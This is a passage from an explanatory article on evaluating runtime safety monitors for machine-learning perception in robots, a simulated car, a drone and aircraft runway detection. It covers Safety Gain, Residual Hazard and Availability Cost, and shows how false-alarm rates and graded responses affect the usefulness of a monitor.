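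These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Ziegler and colleagues chose some of the faults after seeing that an early version handled them well. Repair raised the success rate from 32% to 76% on those faults, and from 47% to 60% on the others. Repair didn't help when the fault was in the front-left foot's contact sensor, which the monitor uses to time the stride. In that case, 71 of 96 runs succeeded with repair, compared with 76 without it.

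### Judging the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of what a monitor does to the system around it. They score safety and progress on the task separately, then average over the situations the robot may meet:

Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual Hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

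Availability Cost = task progress without the monitor − task progress with it

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard that existed without the monitor. A monitor that stops the robot permanently at the start of every run may have a high Safety Gain, but its Availability Cost will be as high as possible.

Guerin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that meets a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and image noise. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects changed implausibly from one image to the next.

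| What the score counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual images with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell this much because a single false alarm ended the whole run. If the monitor wrongly flags 6.5% of images, each independently of the others, it stops the car after an average of about 15 of the 220 images in a run. A car that could resume driving after a stop, unlike the simulated one, would lose less time.

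In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing site from a camera image. The monitor rejected sites that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected every candidate, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when the researchers counted unsafe candidates it caught, but only 0.108 when they compared the sites the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site could leave the drone with a worse one or none, so the Safety Gain was negative on some images.

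### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, April 2026) used the same measures to evaluate three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The position monitor used data from other sensors to check whether the aircraft was within the approach path that the system was designed for. The image monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and amount of edges with those of the training images. The feature monitor checked whether the network's internal features resembled those from correct detections.

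The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The percentages in the table follow from the published scores.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct detections rejected | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position | 23% | 20% | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Features | 20% | 8% | 0.162 | 0.066 |
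| All three | 48% | 39% | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the hazard. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three are complementary, and the combined figure is close to the 51% that three independent monitors would catch. But the combination rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The feature monitor was much better at distinguishing errors from correct detections than the position and image monitors, which barely did so. However, the position monitor is meant to keep the system within its design limits, even where the network still performs adequately.

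The monitors' ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the feature monitor caught only 6% of these errors. The image monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. It also rejected every image with moderate blur, although the network was still right on 58% of those. Its Residual Hazard was zero in both cases because the system never used the network's predictions.

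Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with such monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. They scored each image separately, so the effect on a real landing would depend on how the aircraft responds to a rejected image. Waiting for the next image would do little harm, but an aircraft that broke off the approach after every rejection might never land.

### When failures are rare

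In the landing test, one image in five contained an error. A robot in regular use may fail far less often. Suppose it fails on one run in 1,000, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 runs, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 failures | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 sound runs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are real. A person who checked every alarm would find about 55 false alarms for each real failure, and might well stop checking carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

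Such a monitor can still be worthwhile if false alarms do little harm. Suppose the response prevents harm in half of the failures the monitor catches, so it prevents 45 accidents but causes 4,995 needless stops. This is worthwhile if an accident does more than 111 times as much harm as a needless stop, which is probably true for a delivery robot that pauses for ten seconds in a corridor. But if one needless stop in 100 causes an accident, for instance a rear-end collision, the monitor causes about 50 accidents while preventing 45.

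A graded response reduces the number of needless stops. Suppose the robot only slows down at the first alarm, and stops if a second check with the same recall and false-alarm rate also raises an alarm. If the two checks make errors independently, the robot stops 331 times instead of 5,085, and 81 of these stops, or 24%, are for real failures. The second check misses nine failures that the first one caught. The result would be worse if the checks shared weaknesses, and the robot has to slow down early enough to leave time for the second check.
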